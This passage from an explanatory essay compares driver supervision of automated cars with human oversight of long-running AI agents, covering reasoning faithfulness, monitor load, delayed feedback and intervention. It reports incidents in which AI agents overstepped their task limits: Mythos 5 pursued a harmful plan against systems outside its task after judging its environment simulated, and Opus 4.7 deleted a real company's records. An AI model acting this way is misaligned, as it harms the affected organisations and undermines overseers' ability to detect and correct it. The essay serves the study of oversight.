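Stated reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning that no longer affects that answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) likewise describes evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem takes more computation. Faithful reasoning can still leave out something important, so *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness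 from monitorability, which is how useful the reasoning is to someone trying to detect a problem.

An agent can decide that a system is a test copy without a long calculation, so its reasoning may be a poor guide to whether it has reached that conclusion. Anthropic checked for this with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text. Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19 per cent) the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. The tool's output is sometimes made up, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

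Even the investigators initially relied too much on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), based strong claims about the models' beliefs only on what the models had written. By September, Anthropic regretted making those claims.

The comparison on faithfulness holds better for new cars than for old ones, because with end-to-end driving, as with language models, what people are shown may not reflect what determines the system's behaviour. This also limits what earlier driving experiments can tell us about drivers or AI overseers. In the experiments by Yang and by Wang, the simulated car failed to respond to hazards that had no box on the display, so participants could learn from a missing box that the car would not respond. Where the display is less closely linked to behaviour, people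 who study it carefully may draw the wrong conclusions about what the system will do.

### Hours of work and thousands of actions

A driver supervises one car and may have only a few seconds to act, while an AI agent can work for hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the models complete in half of their attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

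When a model succeeds only half the time, an overseer has to find out whether each attempt worked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its test tasks are tidier than most real work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. It does not give the task length for 99 per cent success, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, but that figure would matter more to someone deciding what to leave unchecked.

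The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, so an overseer who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed nearly 16 hours. Drivers can forget a box on the display once the car has passed the object, but an agent's early mistake can still matter hours later. Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan at around action 70 and carried it out at around action 1,400.

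The delay also gave an overseer far more time to step in than a driver has. The best time to ask questions was near the start. When researchers paused copies of the run shortly after the model had committed to the plan and asked it about real-world effects, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged them. By action 250, only about 15 per cent did.

The number of runs is another problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Reading each for one minute would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude to review them, so people had to trust one AI system to check another.

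Findings about how quickly drivers glance at a display or take the wheel therefore don't transfer to AI oversight. The research on fading attention still applies, and the effect is probably stronger for overseers, because attention has much longer to fade during a 20-hour run than during a 20-minute drive.

### Finding out about a miss

A driver who overlooks a traffic cone usually finds out within seconds. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, so nobody could learn from it until the company discovered it in August.

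Such gaps can distort the trust of even someone who learns perfectly from experience. Suppose an agent gets 5 tasks in every 100 wrong, but its overseer hears about only one of the five. The overseer will conclude that the agent is right 99 per cent of the time rather than 95, and more experience will make the overseer more certain of the wrong figure.

Drivers' feedback is incomplete too, because a car may fail to detect many objects that never enter its path. Some overseers, such as programmers whose software stops working, get quick feedback. The comparison weakens as errors take longer to surface and fails when nobody checks the outcome. A system trained on its overseers' approval may also come to shape what they see, because the training rewards whatever looks right to them.

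### Braking, pausing and undoing

A driver can respond to many hazards with the same movement. Braking may prevent a crash whether the car has missed an object or planned badly, so the driver does not need to know which happened. According to Tesla, pressing the brake or taking over the steering switches off its driving system.

An overseer has more options than a driver, such as rejecting an action, pausing the agent, correcting it and undoing what it has done. Pausing can be safer than braking, because an agent can usually wait for hours while someone investigates, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. But pausing does not repair damage, and in one of the incidents Opus 4.7 had already deleted a real company's records.

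Corrections may also wear off. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions, with a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The table shows how often the model stopped:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
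| Three turns earlier | 40% |

When a driver takes the wheel, the automation is no longer steering. An AI agent keeps acting after an overseer corrects it, so an overseer who sees it follow the correction can't assume that it will still be following it three steps later.

Designers can also make it easier for the agent to stop by itself. In reruns of another incident, researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. An agent that stops by itself in this way is closer to level 4 automation than to level 2.

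### What transfers from driving

| Condition | Does the comparison hold? | What designers can take from driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Human attention and complacency | Yes | Expect people to watch less closely as failures become rarer |
| Independent view | Weakens when checking is slow; fails when the agent's record is the only source | Put evidence from outside the system next to its conclusions |
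| Kind of error | Holds for missed facts and bad plans; fails for wrong aims | Show the planned action as well as what the system has detected |
| Faithfulness | Holds for end-to-end cars; weakens for modular ones | Check that the system acts on what the display shows before testing the display on people |
| Time and number | Fails for response times; holds for fading attention | Test people over long periods with few failures |
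| Feedback | Weakens when errors surface late; fails when nobody checks | Tell people about the failures they missed, since they learn mainly from those they see |
| Intervention | Fails for braking; holds for the two kinds of error | Count needless interventions as well as missed failures |
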